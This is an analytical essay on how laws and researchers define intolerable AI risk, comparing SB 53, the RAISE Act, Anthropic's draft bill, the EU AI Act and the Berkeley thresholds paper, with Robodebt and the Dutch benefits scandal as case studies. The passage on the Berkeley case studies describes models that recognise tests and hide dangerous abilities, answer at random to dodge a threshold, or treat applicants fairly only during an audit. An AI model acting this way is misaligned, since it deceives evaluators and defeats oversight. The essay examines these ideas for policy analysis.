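New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition as SB 53, including the single-incident requirement and the list of causes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both laws give developers 24 hours to alert the authorities if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

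The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 would give the same numbers more force. Politico published the text on 16 October. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, describing the bill as a translation of Anthropic's policy proposals into legislative language. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

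The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would not have to defer to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. After several days of criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on which state laws the bill would override.

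The word "imminent" makes this limit much more permissive than HSE's. A model might create a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 60 people. HSE would consider the same risk from a chemical plant five times too high. Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would struggle to show that such an attack was imminent, so the model would probably stay on the market.

### Limits on total harm

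A limit on single events also misses deaths that happen a few at a time. In the late 1990s, fires, explosions and carbon monoxide from domestic gas killed about one person in 1.5 million in Great Britain each year, or about 38 people in a population of about 57 million. HSE classes an average risk that low as broadly acceptable, but it still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants at greater risk. HSE also accepts that society may reject the total of many small risks even when the average risk to any one person is low.

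Setting a limit on total harm requires choosing a period, a population and a unit. The earlier hiring example covers one year and 2.5 million qualified applicants, of whom the tool wrongly rejected 50,000. It still needs a unit, which means deciding how bad a wrongful rejection is compared with other harms.

A severity scale is one way to define intolerable risk by the harm done. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published an AI harm framework in 2023 that helps with the first step, sorting the harms. It separates tangible harms, such as injury and financial loss, from intangible ones, such as unequal treatment and invasion of privacy. It also separates harm that has happened from harm that could happen. To set a limit, a regulator must then rank the harms by severity.

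A hypothetical scale might have four levels: a brief inconvenience, the loss of several months' income, a permanent disability, and death. The regulator could set a separate yearly maximum for each level, such as 20,000 people who lose several months' income and ten who die. The hiring tool would exceed its limit if the 50,000 rejections counted as second-level harms. With separate maximums, the regulator doesn't have to decide how many lost incomes equal one death. But a system can stay just under every maximum and do more harm overall than one that slightly exceeds a single maximum.

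To get a single total, the regulator needs weights, and the result depends heavily on them. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year, which is one year of life in full health. Suppose a wrongful rejection lowers a person's quality of life by a tenth for six months, a loss of 0.05 quality-adjusted years. Across 50,000 people, the loss is 2,500 years. If a person who dies typically loses 40 such years, the rejections do as much harm as about 62 deaths, which is above California's threshold of 50. But if each rejection lowers quality of life by only a fiftieth, the total falls to 500 years, or about 12 deaths.

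The other units lead to different conclusions about the same tool:

| Unit | Yearly harm from 50,000 wrongful rejections | What the unit leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | None directly | Almost everything a rejected applicant loses |
| Money | $500 million, at $10,000 each | Humiliation, and who bears the loss |
| Quality of life | 500 to 2,500 years, on the weights above | Whether the treatment was unjust |
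| Rights | Up to 50,000 violations, if the errors are discriminatory | How much each person suffered |

An economist might subtract the gains of the people who got the jobs instead, but a regulator concerned with rights probably would not, because one applicant's gain does not excuse discrimination against another. Rights also suit a different sort of limit, such as HSE's "equity-based" criterion, which starts from the premise that everybody has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Applied to hiring, this criterion would cap the error rate for the worst-treated group, whatever the total. Regulators already compare groups' selection rates for a similar purpose.

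HSE found it difficult to choose weights even when every outcome was a death. It noted that there are no generally agreed values for comparing the death of a child with that of an elderly person, or a death from a dreaded cause such as cancer with other deaths. Choosing weights is harder still under the definition that Raman and colleagues adopted in 2025, which includes harm to human rights, inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes in social norms. They chose not to recommend a standard severity scale. Without one, two regulators could accept their definition and disagree about almost every case that involves no deaths.

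### Bans on a use

Lawmakers can avoid these calculations by prohibiting a practice outright. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in force since February 2025, does this for the uses the Act treats as an unacceptable risk. Some of its bans depend on harm. For example, a company may not use AI to distort people's behaviour by manipulating them or exploiting their age, disability or poverty if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

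Other bans require no proof of harm in the individual case. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras. The Act also forbids using only a person's profile to predict that they will commit a crime, and restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places.

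The Act could permit one hiring product and prohibit another that runs on the same model. If the product ranks CVs, the Act classes it as high-risk and permits it subject to safeguards. If it scores applicants' enthusiasm from their faces in a video interview, the European Commission's guidance treats it as prohibited emotion recognition.

None of these bans depends on how much computing power went into a model or how it performs on capability tests. The Act handles the "systemic risk" of general-purpose models under separate rules that do refer to capabilities. The bans don't cover every simple program, though. The Act's definition of an AI system excludes basic software that only follows rules people wrote, so the keyword counter might not be covered.

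Article 5 also bans social scoring, a kind of harm that the American laws leave out. In social scoring, an organisation rates people by their behaviour or character and then treats them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. CalMatters (2025) notes that SB 53 does not apply to the systems governments use to score people, even when the scores can lead to a denial of services or an accusation of fraud.

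A ban makes most sense when the objection is moral. HSE observes that some people think certain hazards "should not be entertained at all", and a comparison of costs and benefits cannot account for that view. A ban is also easier to enforce than a limit, because an inspector only has to establish what the software does. But lawmakers who impose a ban apply a single forecast to every case, so they will sometimes forbid a harmless product. A new practice with equally bad effects is also not banned until they notice it and amend the law.

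Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that frontier laws should concentrate on models with exceptionally dangerous capabilities, and that laws on how people use AI should deal with discrimination and surveillance. This division has practical advantages, since the two kinds of risk often involve different evidence and different responsible companies. It explains why SB 53 omits hiring discrimination, but it doesn't establish that such discrimination is tolerable. Laws on use can also stop a system altogether, as Europe's bans on certain uses show.

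### Safety beyond the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the general case for looking beyond the model in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. One of their examples is phishing, where a criminal's email tricks the recipient into opening a malicious link or attachment. The criminal can ask a model for an ordinary marketing email and add the link afterwards. Nothing in the request reveals the plan, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, such as in the filters email services already use.

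The argument is strongest when harmful and harmless uses of a model involve the same kinds of requests, as they do in hiring. A request to rank CVs does not indicate how many firms will rely on the model's answers.

The argument for defining intolerable risk by the harm done is less persuasive for biological weapons. Few people have an innocent need for complete instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible, so a developer can block such requests with fairly little disruption to everyone else. Later defences, such as screening orders for dangerous genetic material, may also fail. The setting in which a model is used still affects the risk, but the model's abilities account for more of it than they do in hiring.

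SB 53 adopts a small part of this approach. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without using a general-purpose model. An evaluator applying the definition therefore has to examine both the model and the information already available from other sources.

### Forecasting harm before release

The main objection to impact-based definitions is that a developer has to decide whether to release a model before any harm has occurred. The developer can test the model's capabilities, but the number of users, their intentions and the strength of other people's defences are partly unknown. Raman and colleagues, who favour counting impact, concede that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may produce a very broad range instead of a clear threshold.

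The range widens quickly because each estimate multiplies the others. Suppose the chance of an attack depends on how many groups try, how often the model gets them past the hardest step, and how often the authorities fail to stop them. If the high estimate for each factor is ten times the low one, the highest overall estimate is 1,000 times the lowest. An analyst might conclude that the yearly chance of a disaster is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 is inside that range, so the analyst could not tell whether the model was tolerable. A regulator who always assumed the worst would block many safe models, and HSE acknowledges that worst-case reasoning tends to overestimate risk.

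Supporters of impact-based limits can reply that a regulator doesn't need a good forecast if it can monitor the harm and withdraw the system when harm approaches the limit. This is a reasonable plan for the hiring tool, because its errors are frequent enough for evidence to accumulate within months, and employers can go back to reading CVs themselves. The regulator would need access to employers' records and the authority to order a halt, but it wouldn't need to predict how popular the tool will become.

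Even in this favourable case, people suffer harm while the regulator gathers evidence. At 50,000 wrongful rejections a year, 75,000 people would lose a fair chance at a job during an 18-month investigation. Withdrawal would protect only later applicants. A policy of monitoring therefore needs a deadline for acting as well as a limit on harm.

Monitoring fails for sudden catastrophes, since the first clear evidence may be the catastrophe itself. A record without disasters is also weak evidence of safety. To confirm from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a disaster is rarer than 1 in 5,000 a year, a regulator would need about 15,000 years of observation without one. For industrial plants, regulators can shorten the wait by observing many similar sites at once. But Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that only about 30 notable models will be above California's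 computing threshold by 2027, and watching all 30 for a year would provide only 30 years of observation. Testing for dangerous abilities before release is therefore essential for such risks, even under a definition based on harm.

The regulator must also be able to see the harm. SB 53 requires reports when a catastrophic risk leads to harm, and for some lesser events, including a loss of control that injures someone and deception by a model that seriously raises catastrophic risk. It does not require reports of wrongful rejections or other gradual harm. CalMatters notes that the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests. This makes it difficult for outsiders to add up the harm themselves.

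Finally, withdrawal may be impossible or come too late. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can keep a copy and run it after the developer withdraws the model. A model that stays on the company's own computers is easier to switch off, but businesses come to depend on it. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the court would have to consider those businesses' losses before it blocked a model. As more firms rely on a hiring tool, its errors do more harm, but an order to stop using it would also cause more disruption.

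## Why the Berkeley authors widened their definition

In November 2024, UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published *Toward Thresholds for Intolerable Risks Posed by Frontier AI Models*, a working paper by Anthony Barrett, Jessica Newman and three colleagues. The paper defined intolerable risk by a model's capabilities. In February 2025 the centre published a revised version by Raman and colleagues, which also counted harm that builds up as people use AI. Four of the five authors worked on both versions, so most of the group had changed its mind.

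### What changed

In a short note on the history of their paper, Raman and colleagues say that the November draft sorted intolerable risks by capability and dealt only with malicious use. It left "other unacceptable uses, impacts, and limitations" out of the intolerable category. That definition could cover a model that helped a novice make a nerve agent, but not a biased credit-scoring model, however many people it turned down. Raman and colleagues may still have thought the excluded harms serious, since the note concerns only what the draft called intolerable.

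The February definition covers severe harm to public safety and human rights, and adds inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes in values and social norms. The harm may come from deliberate misuse, a system's failure, an unintended chain of events, or several failures that spread or coincide.

Unlike OpenAI's criteria, this definition does not require the harm to be new, or to be either instantaneous or beyond remedy. Ten years of biased lending could therefore meet it even if courts could compensate the victims. Raman and colleagues also warn against accepting a risk from AI because a similar risk already exists and nobody has dealt with it. They make this point about capability tests, but it applies equally to discrimination.

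However, the definition still covers only frontier models. A bank's simple credit-scoring formula could not count as an intolerable risk, even if it did as much harm as a frontier model. The authors widened the kinds of harm that count but not the kinds of model, so their definition is only partly based on impact.

### The reasons they gave

Raman and colleagues held a roundtable in Berkeley on 12 November 2024, before they released the draft, and an online workshop on 16 December to collect comments on it. They say the workshop "greatly influenced" the revision. Participants in the two events came from universities, companies, civil society and government, and did not necessarily endorse the result. The workshop helps explain why the authors widened their definition, but it is not evidence that they were right to, because they do not report who argued for the change or on what grounds.

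They also point to European policy. Three days after the workshop, the European Commission published its *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that developers would have to assess. The first draft had already included large-scale discrimination, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The second draft supported adding discrimination more strongly than adding job losses, because it mentioned economic stability only among additional risks to consider. Drafts are also unreliable support because they can change. In March 2025 the third draft moved discrimination to an optional list, which the Center for Democracy & Technology criticized in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).

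The Berkeley authors also feared that specialised thresholds for advanced and sometimes futuristic abilities would draw attention away from hazards that already exist. They cite *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024), a paper on military AI. *Mind the Gap* argues that fear of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons led policymakers to concentrate on how much computing power went into a model and on whether its developer released the weights. For example, a 2023 American executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Almost no model had passed that threshold, so the requirement did not cover the models that armed forces were already using.

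Khlaaf and colleagues contrast these hypothetical weapons with AI systems that armies use for surveillance and choosing targets. They cite three Israeli systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which they say relied on faulty personal data and contributed to a significant civilian death toll in Gaza. None of the three is a general-purpose model.

This is good support for the view that a rule built around one feared ability can miss severe harm from less advanced systems. It is much weaker support for adding discrimination and job losses. Almost anyone would count the harm in *Mind the Gap*, death in war, as severe, but the Berkeley authors needed to show that lost loans and lost jobs can be severe too. The executive order's omission also doesn't prove that concern about weapons caused policymakers to neglect other dangers, since they might have ignored military surveillance anyway. Khlaaf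 and colleagues also propose different remedies. They want developers to keep personal data out of training, and governments to consider separating military systems from commercial models.

The last reason is accountability. Raman and colleagues say that a definition based on capabilities leaves out long-term harms such as large-scale discrimination, and so neglects industry's responsibility for them. They cite *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), which classifies harms to society by who is responsible. Stuart Russell also took part in the Berkeley discussions. Critch and Russell ask whether one group is accountable for a technology, and whether its creators expected a major impact, expected harm, and intended that harm. The answers lead to six types of risk, two of which matter most here. In "diffusion of responsibility", no single institution is primarily responsible for the harm. In "willful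 indifference", a company foresees harm as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence and allows it.

In one of their invented stories, scientists release an algorithm that answers questions about people from public and purchasable data. Employers use it to ask whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders struggle to find work, and some steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm, which directs them towards unemployed people. News of the resulting arrests feeds into later predictions, so those people find it even harder to get a job. Nobody planned this cycle, and each employer sees only its own part of it.

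The accountability argument fits cases of willful indifference. If a developer knows that its model is biased and sells it to banks anyway, a threshold for discrimination could force it to act. The hiring story supports the Berkeley authors less, because the harm comes from the combined behaviour of employers, police and the algorithm's creators. Critch and Russell conclude that auditing individual companies will not be enough, and that some institution must monitor the interactions between many companies' systems. *TASRA* therefore supports counting such harms, but casts doubt on whether thresholds for individual developers can prevent them.

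### The argument in four premises

Raman and colleagues do not set out their reasons as a formal argument. The following is a reconstruction from several parts of their paper:

1. AI can do severe harm without having advanced capabilities.
2. Harm accumulates as AI spreads in critical domains such as lending and health care.
3. Accumulated harm can become intolerable.
4. Thresholds for frontier developers are a suitable remedy.

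If all four are true, frontier developers and their regulators should set thresholds for accumulated harm as well as for dangerous abilities.

The authors base the premise about capabilities on the weaknesses of current models, especially when those models are combined with smaller, specialised tools. Their evidence of discrimination includes an analysis of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and a study of facial recognition. These systems show that an unsophisticated program might do serious harm, but neither is a frontier model, so they are weak evidence of how often frontier models discriminate.

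*TASRA* gives an example of why the spread of a system matters. A chatbot that persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park gives that person a pleasant walk, but if a million copies each persuade someone to go at the same time, the park becomes dangerously, or at least miserably, crowded. Each piece of advice is harmless alone, so testing a single conversation would reveal nothing wrong.

Critch and Russell use lead in food to show how small harms become serious. The amount in one meal may be imperceptible, but over time it can damage a person's mental health, so regulators test food for it. The comparison suits a person whom biased software rejects repeatedly. It is less convincing for 50,000 people who are each wrongly rejected once, because lead builds up in one body while these rejections fall on different people. Their combined harm could still be intolerable, but that needs a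 separate argument about adding up losses across people.

The final premise depends on how the industry is organised. Raman and colleagues focus on models because a single large model often underlies many applications, including narrow ones. If 1,000 hiring products inherit a bias from one model, its developer may be able to reduce the bias in all of them at once, which should be easier than persuading 1,000 firms to reduce it separately. This is a good reason to give developers some responsibility.

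Yet the less a harm depends on advanced capabilities, the less likely a threshold for frontier developers is to prevent it. Suppose 10,000 employers use equally biased hiring software, and 3,000 of them use products built on frontier models. Even a perfectly enforced threshold for frontier developers would leave 7,000 employers using biased software. The premises are still consistent, but they support the weaker conclusion that such thresholds can address the share of accumulated harm done through frontier models. That share will grow if employers replace older software with products built on general-purpose models.

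The Berkeley authors also claim that the "highest probability of insidious risks" will likely come from the cumulative effect of high-impact systems, meaning AI systems that shape important decisions about people. They cite recent policy developments and their workshops in support but give no estimate. If "insidious" means gradual and easy to overlook, the claim is close to true by definition. If they mean that cumulative harm is more likely than a weapons attack, the claim is plausible, because organisations make decisions with such systems every day. But a more probable harm may be far less severe, so this would not show that it is the greater risk. Their argument does not need the claim, because cumulative harm can belong on a list of intolerable risks without being the most likely one.

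### Eight categories, few numbers

Raman and colleagues apply their definition to eight categories of risk and propose thresholds for each. The table lists the main thresholds in simplified form.

| Category | A model crosses the proposed threshold if, for example |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | It helps attackers substantially more than existing sources do |
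| Cyberattacks | It can help create new or highly sophisticated attacks |
| Model autonomy | It can copy itself, or greatly speeds up AI research |
| Persuasion and manipulation | It makes fraud more effective than existing methods, or spreads misinformation that does immediate severe harm |
| Deception | It can persistently mislead the people testing its abilities or safety |
| Toxicity, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent | It produces illegal material on request, or its output is strongly linked to large-scale violence |
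| Discrimination | Its bias is above industry standards and leads to substantially unequal outcomes |
| Socioeconomic disruption | It can displace many jobs and leave large groups destitute |

Discrimination and socioeconomic disruption are where the wider definition makes the most difference, so their thresholds deserve a closer look.

The discrimination threshold requires bias evaluations to "exceed acceptable industry standards for fairness metrics" and a "substantial disparity in outcomes or effectiveness". The authors do not say which industry standards they mean or how large a disparity is substantial. If companies adopted a lax standard, the threshold would be lax too. This is an odd choice, because the authors argue elsewhere in the paper that industry should not set risk tolerances alone.

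The authors also recommend regular audits, and a footnote gives a numerical range for judging the results. Auditors would divide one group's rate of good outcomes by another's, and a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 would typically indicate little disparity. If a bank approves 50 per cent of applicants from one group and 42 per cent from another, the ratio is 42 ÷ 50 = 0.84, and the bank passes. If it approves 35 per cent of the second group instead, the ratio is 0.70, and it fails.

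The range has a small technical flaw. If the bank approves 50 per cent of one group and 41 per cent of the other, dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.82, which passes, but dividing the higher by the lower gives 1.22, which fails. An auditor would need to decide in advance which group's rate to divide by.

The authors add that the ratio means little unless auditors also check combinations of characteristics. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of four groups. It approves 60 younger women, 40 older women, 40 younger men and 60 older men. Women and men have the same overall approval rate, as do younger and older people, so both ratios are 1. But older women are two-thirds as likely as older men to get a loan.

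A more serious problem is that the ratio does not measure how many people are harmed. Suppose the bank with the ratio of 0.84 receives a million applications a year from the disadvantaged group. It would approve 500,000 of them at equal approval rates but approves 420,000, so 80,000 people lose out. If a small lender with a ratio of 0.70 receives 1,000 such applications and approves 350 instead of 500, 150 people lose out, yet only the small lender fails the audit. The footnote suggests classing groups by size, with more than 5,000 people as large-scale, but it does not connect this to the number of people harmed. The authors widened their definition because harm grows as AI spreads, but the only number they give for discrimination does not change with the scale of use.

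The threshold for socioeconomic disruption has no number. It applies to systems capable of "displacing a substantial number of jobs without adequate mitigations" such as basic income plans. The displacement must also leave large groups impoverished "with no means to subsist". This wording mixes the two kinds of definition, since it refers both to what a system can do and to what then happens to people.

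This threshold is extremely high. It would probably not apply if a million people lost their careers but could subsist on state benefits. Whether it applies also depends on policies that a developer does not control, so the same model could be intolerable in a country without unemployment benefits and tolerable in one with generous benefits. A developer deciding whether to release the model would have to forecast both the job losses and the government's response.

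The weapons thresholds are much more precise. One applies when a model raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points. Another applies when a model closes at least half the gap between non-experts' and experts' scores and the gain is at least 10 points. If non-experts score 30 and experts score 70, a model crosses this threshold by raising non-experts to 50. If they score 60 and 74, closing half the gap is not enough, because the gain is only 7 points.

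But a precise threshold can still be too lenient. In the earlier invented example, there are two attempted biological attacks a year and the limit is 0.01 additional successes. A model that raised each group's chance of success by 24 percentage points would pass the Berkeley test and add 0.48 successful attacks a year, or 48 times the limit. Raman and colleagues chose 25 points to represent a substantial increase rather than deriving it from a limit on deaths, and they call the recommendation provisional. The lack of numbers for discrimination is a weakness, but the numbers for weapons also depend on judgement.

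### What the case studies leave out

Three case studies show how the thresholds might work in practice. They cover weapons, models that deceive their evaluators, and misinformation. None is about hiring or credit, although the authors mention credit scoring as an example of discrimination and cite a job-screening tool as evidence for socioeconomic disruption.

The study of deception is mainly about protecting other tests, because a model that can recognise a test might hide a dangerous ability until after release. The authors tentatively propose a threshold of 60 per cent for correctly distinguishing a test from real use, where guessing would score 50 per cent. They admit that a deceptive model could deliberately answer at random. A model might also defeat an audit for bias by treating applicants fairly only when it recognised the audit. But the threshold measures an ability, so the study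 does not help to set a limit on accumulated harm.

Misinformation is the closest of the three to hiring discrimination. The authors focus on unintentional false statements, and they separate the chance that a model produces one from the damage the statement does. That damage depends on where people use the model, how fast the statement spreads and whether anyone can undo its effects. Wrong advice about house plants usually matters less than wrong advice about medicine. When both the uncertainty and the estimated risk are high, the authors would forbid using the model for sensitive purposes.

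A regulator could adapt this method to hiring by setting stricter limits where a rejection does the most damage. However, the threshold the authors propose for misinformation, the only compounding harm they study in detail, requires "immediate severe harms" that could become worse as the statement spreads. Their example is false information about vaccines during a pandemic. A gradual loss of trust in the news would probably not meet this threshold, even though they discuss that harm at length.

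Another of their recommendations favours the older priorities. They suggest that it may be appropriate to begin with the risks society has the fewest defences against, and note that physical defences against weapons are often slower and more expensive to build than software patches. Society already has some defences against discrimination, such as courts and equality laws, so a government that followed this advice might still deal with weapons first.

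### The defence of imperfect thresholds

Raman and colleagues anticipate some of these criticisms. They call for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, because evidence is scarce and the possible harm is devastating. They present their work as a starting point and deliberately leave some numbers blank. One template describes AI research speeding up by y per cent while the likelihood of losing control of a model rises by z per cent.

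The Berkeley authors also have a reason to leave the numbers to others, since societies tolerate different risks. Damage that a rich country could afford to repair might be a catastrophe in a poor one. Unequal treatment may also cause deeper distrust among people whom institutions have mistreated before. A single figure would not suit every country. This is a reasonable defence of the missing numbers, but regulators would still need a way to calculate their own, such as the method of Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung. The Berkeley authors list several techniques for estimating severity and likelihood but never work through an example for discrimination or job losses.

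The authors answer another likely criticism by proposing different responses to different risks. It would be strange to stop training a general-purpose model because some employers use it to reject applicants unfairly. For weapons, where good tests may be possible, they would allow strict capability thresholds that stop development or deployment. For compounding harms, they suggest restricting certain uses or requiring safeguards. They also suggest that regulators could keep models out of areas such as lending and health care while estimates of the risk are very uncertain, even if the risk is below a critical level.

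This flexibility makes the wider definition more practical but "intolerable" harder to interpret. The authors call intolerable risks "absolute" and think no benefit could justify accepting them, yet they say that crossing some of their thresholds should lead only to stronger risk management. These positions are compatible if each threshold is set some way below the intolerable level. The authors explain this well for autonomy, where a developer might have to stop at self-replication and the threshold is set several levels earlier. They do not describe separate levels for discrimination, so a developer whose model produced a ratio of 0.70 would not know whether to withdraw it from lending or only improve it.

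The companies would instead keep these harms out of frontier frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) explains that many developers already have broad policies for managing risk, and that frontier frameworks add scrutiny for the most severe, large-scale risks, which conventional methods may not be able to handle. On this view, a developer can take discrimination seriously without classifying it as an intolerable risk.

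That answer is unconvincing because the label has consequences. At Seoul, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring an intolerable risk below its threshold. An ordinary policy on bias need not contain that promise. The Berkeley authors therefore have good reason to care about the label, though a law against discrimination in lending could create a stronger duty than a voluntary framework and could also apply to simple software.

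### Later versions of the argument

The five authors returned to the subject four months later in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025). They list all eight categories and warn that self-regulation leaves gaps in protection against systems that worsen inequality. But their case for refusing a release relies mostly on cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomy. For example, they cite Google's admission that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic's decision to add safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4.

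Newman and colleagues mention discrimination mainly as a lesson from the past, a harm that has persisted despite years of attention. They do not name a model that a developer should have withheld because of discrimination or job losses. They may have chosen the most urgent examples for a short article, since companies were reporting that their models had come close to capability thresholds. Still, to show why a developer might have to withhold a model, they used the kinds of risk that a capability-based definition already covers.

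The wider concern about accountability continues in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, where Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that people too often treat risk as an objective property of a model, when it also depends on human choices about what to name, measure and fix. They published the article that September, after leaders of the largest AI companies had issued new warnings about catastrophe, and ask what AI is already doing to people and their rights.

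One of their examples is the breach of Hugging Face by an OpenAI model. News reports described a "rogue" agent and an AI out of control, but Domino and Weedon point out that an independent investigation had described several human design decisions that contributed to the breach. They also discuss a June 2026 US export-control order that led Anthropic to suspend access to a new model. Discussion of the order centred on the model's capabilities and on risk thresholds, although the government had provided no clear process or standard of evidence. In their view, treating the risk as a property of the model makes AI companies and technical experts responsible for managing it and pushes aside questions about rights and accountability.

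Domino and Weedon thus share the Berkeley authors' worry about what a narrow focus on models leaves out, but their argument also counts against the Berkeley remedy. A discrimination threshold for frontier developers would still treat bias largely as something to measure in a model, and the developer would probably do much of the measuring. Raman and colleagues reduce this problem by asking that affected communities help identify likely harms. Even so, a threshold alone would give no explanation, appeal or compensation to a person refused a loan by a biased system.

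## Severe harm from simple systems

The Berkeley argument for a wider definition rests on the premise that AI can do severe harm without advanced capabilities. Two government systems, one in Australia and one in the Netherlands, are good tests of this premise because courts and official inquiries later examined what went wrong. The Australian system did little more than divide a year's income by 26. The Dutch one used machine learning, but only to rank benefit applications by risk.

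### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary of the official inquiry, explains that the scheme pursued debts going back to the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging".

A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only a figure for the whole year. The system compared the tax record with the income the person had reported. If the two differed, it sent the person a request to explain, which could mean finding payslips several years old. If the person did not explain, it spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

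In a simplified version of the real rules, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 in that fortnight. A student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total, then stops work and correctly claims the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights, so the student owes nothing. But the system averages the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights to get A$1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit by (1,000 − 200) × 0.5 = A$400. It therefore bills the student for 13 × 400 = A$5,200.

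The same calculation would be correct for someone who actually earned A$1,000 every fortnight. But Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that many people on benefits have irregular work. Students were especially exposed to this error because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

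*Accountability and justice*, a report from an Australian Senate inquiry, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's later statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. According to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), some people went without food as a result, and some took their own lives.

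The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, the same month the Federal Court found the method unlawful. In 2020 it cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that victims received about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, on top of their refunds. They appealed for more after the royal commission uncovered new evidence, and on 23 June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 for each of about 125,000 registered claimants.

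The lawyers running the settlement expected to make most standard payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who asked for an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds the debts alleged under the scheme.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

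Dutch parents can receive an allowance towards the cost of childcare. The tax administration pays it in advance and checks afterwards whether the family was entitled to it. From 2013 the administration used a risk-classification model to help decide which applications to check. Developers trained it on past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. The model gave each new application a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that these officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

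One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The administration dropped this indicator in October 2018. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that using it had been unlawful and discriminatory, since a foreign parent living legally in the country could have the same right to the allowance as a Dutch one. The authority also found that in 2018 the administration still held records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch people, which it should have deleted years earlier. The authority fined the administration €2.75 million in December 2021.

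A high score led only to a check. Officials' decisions after that caused the worst financial damage. For years they applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a parent who could not prove a small part of the childcare costs lost the whole year's allowance. For example, a family with costs of €12,000 and an allowance of €10,000 that couldn't document €200 of its spending would have had to repay all €10,000. A proportionate correction would have been about €167 (10,000 × 200 ÷ 12,000). Officials also refused payment plans to parents they accused of intent or gross negligence, so such a debt could quickly become unmanageable.

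A parliamentary committee condemned the affair in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The state now compensates parents for unjust treatment between 2005 and 2019. *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026), a progress report from the junior minister responsible, reports 69,577 applicants and 43,753 recognised victims by the end of 2025. Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400. The compensation formula includes 25 per cent of the amount the parent wrongly lost and €500 for every half-year the problem lasted.

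By then the government had spent about €6.9 billion on the recovery operation, according to written answers in the Dutch parliamentary finance committee's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Just over €1.7 billion of this was core compensation for parents. The operation also covers debt relief, support for families, payments to children and former partners, and a large staff. It has been slow, and the compensation office had missed 14,083 of the 17,937 deadlines that judges had set for it to decide cases.

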